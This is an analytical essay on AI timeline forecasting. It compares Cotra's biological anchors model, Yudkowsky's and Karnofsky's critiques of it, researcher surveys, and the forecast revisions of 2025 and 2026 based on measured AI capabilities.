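Yudkowsky argued that the date of human-level AI depends on the computing power available, what people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Human-level AI arrives when the available computing power rises to meet the requirement, which falls as knowledge grows, but forecasters can plot only the available power. The brain shows only how much computing power evolution needed, and evolution's methods differ from an engineer's. He pointed out that a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody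 would predict human-level AI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought comparing computing operations seemed more reasonable only because people know less about how brains use them.

Cotra's model assumed that the computation required would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that a steady decline at this rate could not describe the past, because it would mean that the methods from before the transformer could have matched GPT-2 with about twice the computation, and that the Go methods of 2006 could have reached professional level with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo used. The LSTM experiments support him on language models, since the transformer's advantage was far more than twofold and grew with scale.

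Yudkowsky also argued that new methods change the basic way machines use computing power. When Moravec made his forecast, programmers mostly wrote a program and ran it, so he had little reason to allow for an enormous training phase. Even in 2007, the winning entry in a well-known contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, because nobody knew how to get much more out of one large model. Yudkowsky expected further such changes, which would make Cotra's figures for parameters and examples irrelevant.

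### A rough bound or a starting point

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the biological anchors model was useful as a bound, as he had argued earlier in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He reasoned that once someone can afford to build transformative AI by an expensive brute-force method, somebody will probably build it by that method or a cheaper one. The model therefore gives a rough latest date for transformative AI, and a new method could only make it arrive sooner.

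The bound holds only if the expensive approach works, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a model with GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought a similar design was a strong contender, given decades to improve it.

Cotra agreed that routes needing less computation made her dates too late, but thought that regulation, safety testing and shortages of data could make them too early, especially in the near term. She therefore treated 2050 as a central estimate, whereas Karnofsky treated it as a bound. Yudkowsky's criticism applies fully to her position but only partly to Karnofsky's.

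One reader of Cotra's announcement defended the model as a starting distribution. He wrote that people who disagreed with its numbers should replace them instead of averaging her date with dates from other methods. For instance, someone who thinks data is the main obstacle can raise the training requirement and let it fall as fast as data collection improves. This is a good defence of the framework, but if the date depends on whatever numbers the user puts in, we can no longer claim to learn much about it from the brain.

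Yudkowsky was right that the amount of computation the brain uses does not determine how much another design will need. Cotra's anchors all start from biology, yet they span a factor of 10¹³. Yudkowsky was also right about where the forecast was most likely to go wrong, since its largest error was in how fast better knowledge reduces the computation needed. He said in 2021 that Cotra's dates were too late.

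Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about scaling. The systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 came out of the same line of work as GPT-3, with more computation and many improvements. Alexander counts only one break in the trends since Cotra wrote, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and he doesn't think it amounts to the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. A forecast based on computing power can therefore be informative if its growth rates are right. Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so the average falls near the most plausible ones, but Alexander cannot tell whether that was good design or luck.

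Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagree about Moravec's 1988 forecast that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. Karnofsky called it impressive because most people at the time would have said that human-level AI was nowhere near. The comparison is fair, but 2020 passed without such a machine. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky repeated that it would have been better to say "I don't know". Commenters replied that he had made predictions too, including an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030 and a guess in December 2022 that human-level AI would take surprisingly long.

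### What researchers say in surveys

Surveys avoid relying on one person's model, but their results depend heavily on the question. In *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon* (2020), Bergal reviewed a survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues, which asked machine-learning researchers how likely human-level machine intelligence was by various dates. The respondents gave it more than a 5% chance within 20 years. But they gave low odds that machines would automate all jobs within 50 years, even though a machine that can do everything people can should be able to do their jobs. Bergal concluded that such surveys deserve little weight.

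Some forecasts extrapolate from how far the field has already come. The economist Robin Hanson asked researchers with at least 20 years in their subfields how much of the distance to human-level ability had been covered in that time. Most said 5% to 10%, so he estimated that the rest would take another 300 to 400 years. Similar questions in Grace's survey gave about 36 years for all respondents and 140 for those with 20 years of experience. Bergal thought the difference might come from the period people had in mind, since progress had been slow for most of those 20 years and fast only at the end.

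In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, AI Impacts also asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade if the cost of computing had fallen only half as far, or if there had been half as much researcher effort, funding, training data or progress in algorithms. Respondents thought all five had mattered. The questions were about past progress, so the answers don't show what cheaper computing could achieve without the other four.

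A survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025, came closer to that question. It had 475 respondents, and 76% of those who answered thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence. Most of these researchers evidently doubt that better hardware alone would be enough. But scaling up also takes more data and money, and the wording doesn't make clear whether methods such as reinforcement learning for reasoning count as current approaches. The survey also predates the mathematical results of 2026.

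Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records on other subjects, did worse than Cotra at predicting spending on training, the input that grew most. According to a comment on Yudkowsky's 2025 post, they predicted in 2022 that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. The electricity alone for training Grok 4 would have cost nearly $35 million. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion by 2025 was much closer to what companies actually spent.

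Bergal predicted that limits on spending would slow the growth in computation used to train AI. By OpenAI's figures, the computation in the largest training runs grew about 11.5-fold a year from 2012 to 2018. If spending alone had sustained that rate, the cost of a run would have risen from $10 million in 2018 to $175 billion in 2022. Growth did slow, to about four- or fivefold a year, although Epoch AI later found that the original trend was overstated. Bergal was less sure that AI progress would slow with it, and experience since then suggests that she was right to treat the two separately.

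### What moved the forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Most recent forecasts start from what AI systems can do rather than how much a brain computes. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolates METR's time horizons. If the horizon doubles every 170 days, models will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, and at that point automation might begin to speed up AI research substantially. Computing power matters to this forecast mainly as a limit on progress, because its growth will probably begin to slow towards the end of those four years.

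The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines the two approaches. Its model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach an "Automated Coder", AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The model is structured much like Cotra's, but it uses measurements of AI instead of the brain. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, made only slight further changes.

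Cotra, who now works at METR, also revised her forecast quickly. In January 2026 she predicted that the best models would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released in February reached roughly 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she called her forecast much too conservative. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks that long. She also suspected that time horizons might soon matter less, since people can usually divide a project of several months into parts, and teams of AI agents might do the same. She gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without people by the end of 2026 and thought it much more likely within three to five years, with doubts about judgement and creativity rather than computing power.

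In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. All the forecasters behind the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

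In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of the year, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July.

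None of these revisions happened because chips were getting cheaper faster than expected. Revenue on that scale matters indirectly, because it lets companies keep buying chips. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) discusses revenue alongside time horizons and early signs that AI is helping to build AI, but it also notes that AI still has difficulty running a business. The largest revision, in November, was based mainly on automated research. A speedup estimated at one company is weak evidence for such a precise date, and automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments. If those experiments are the main constraint, automating their design will speed up progress much less than the forecast assumes.
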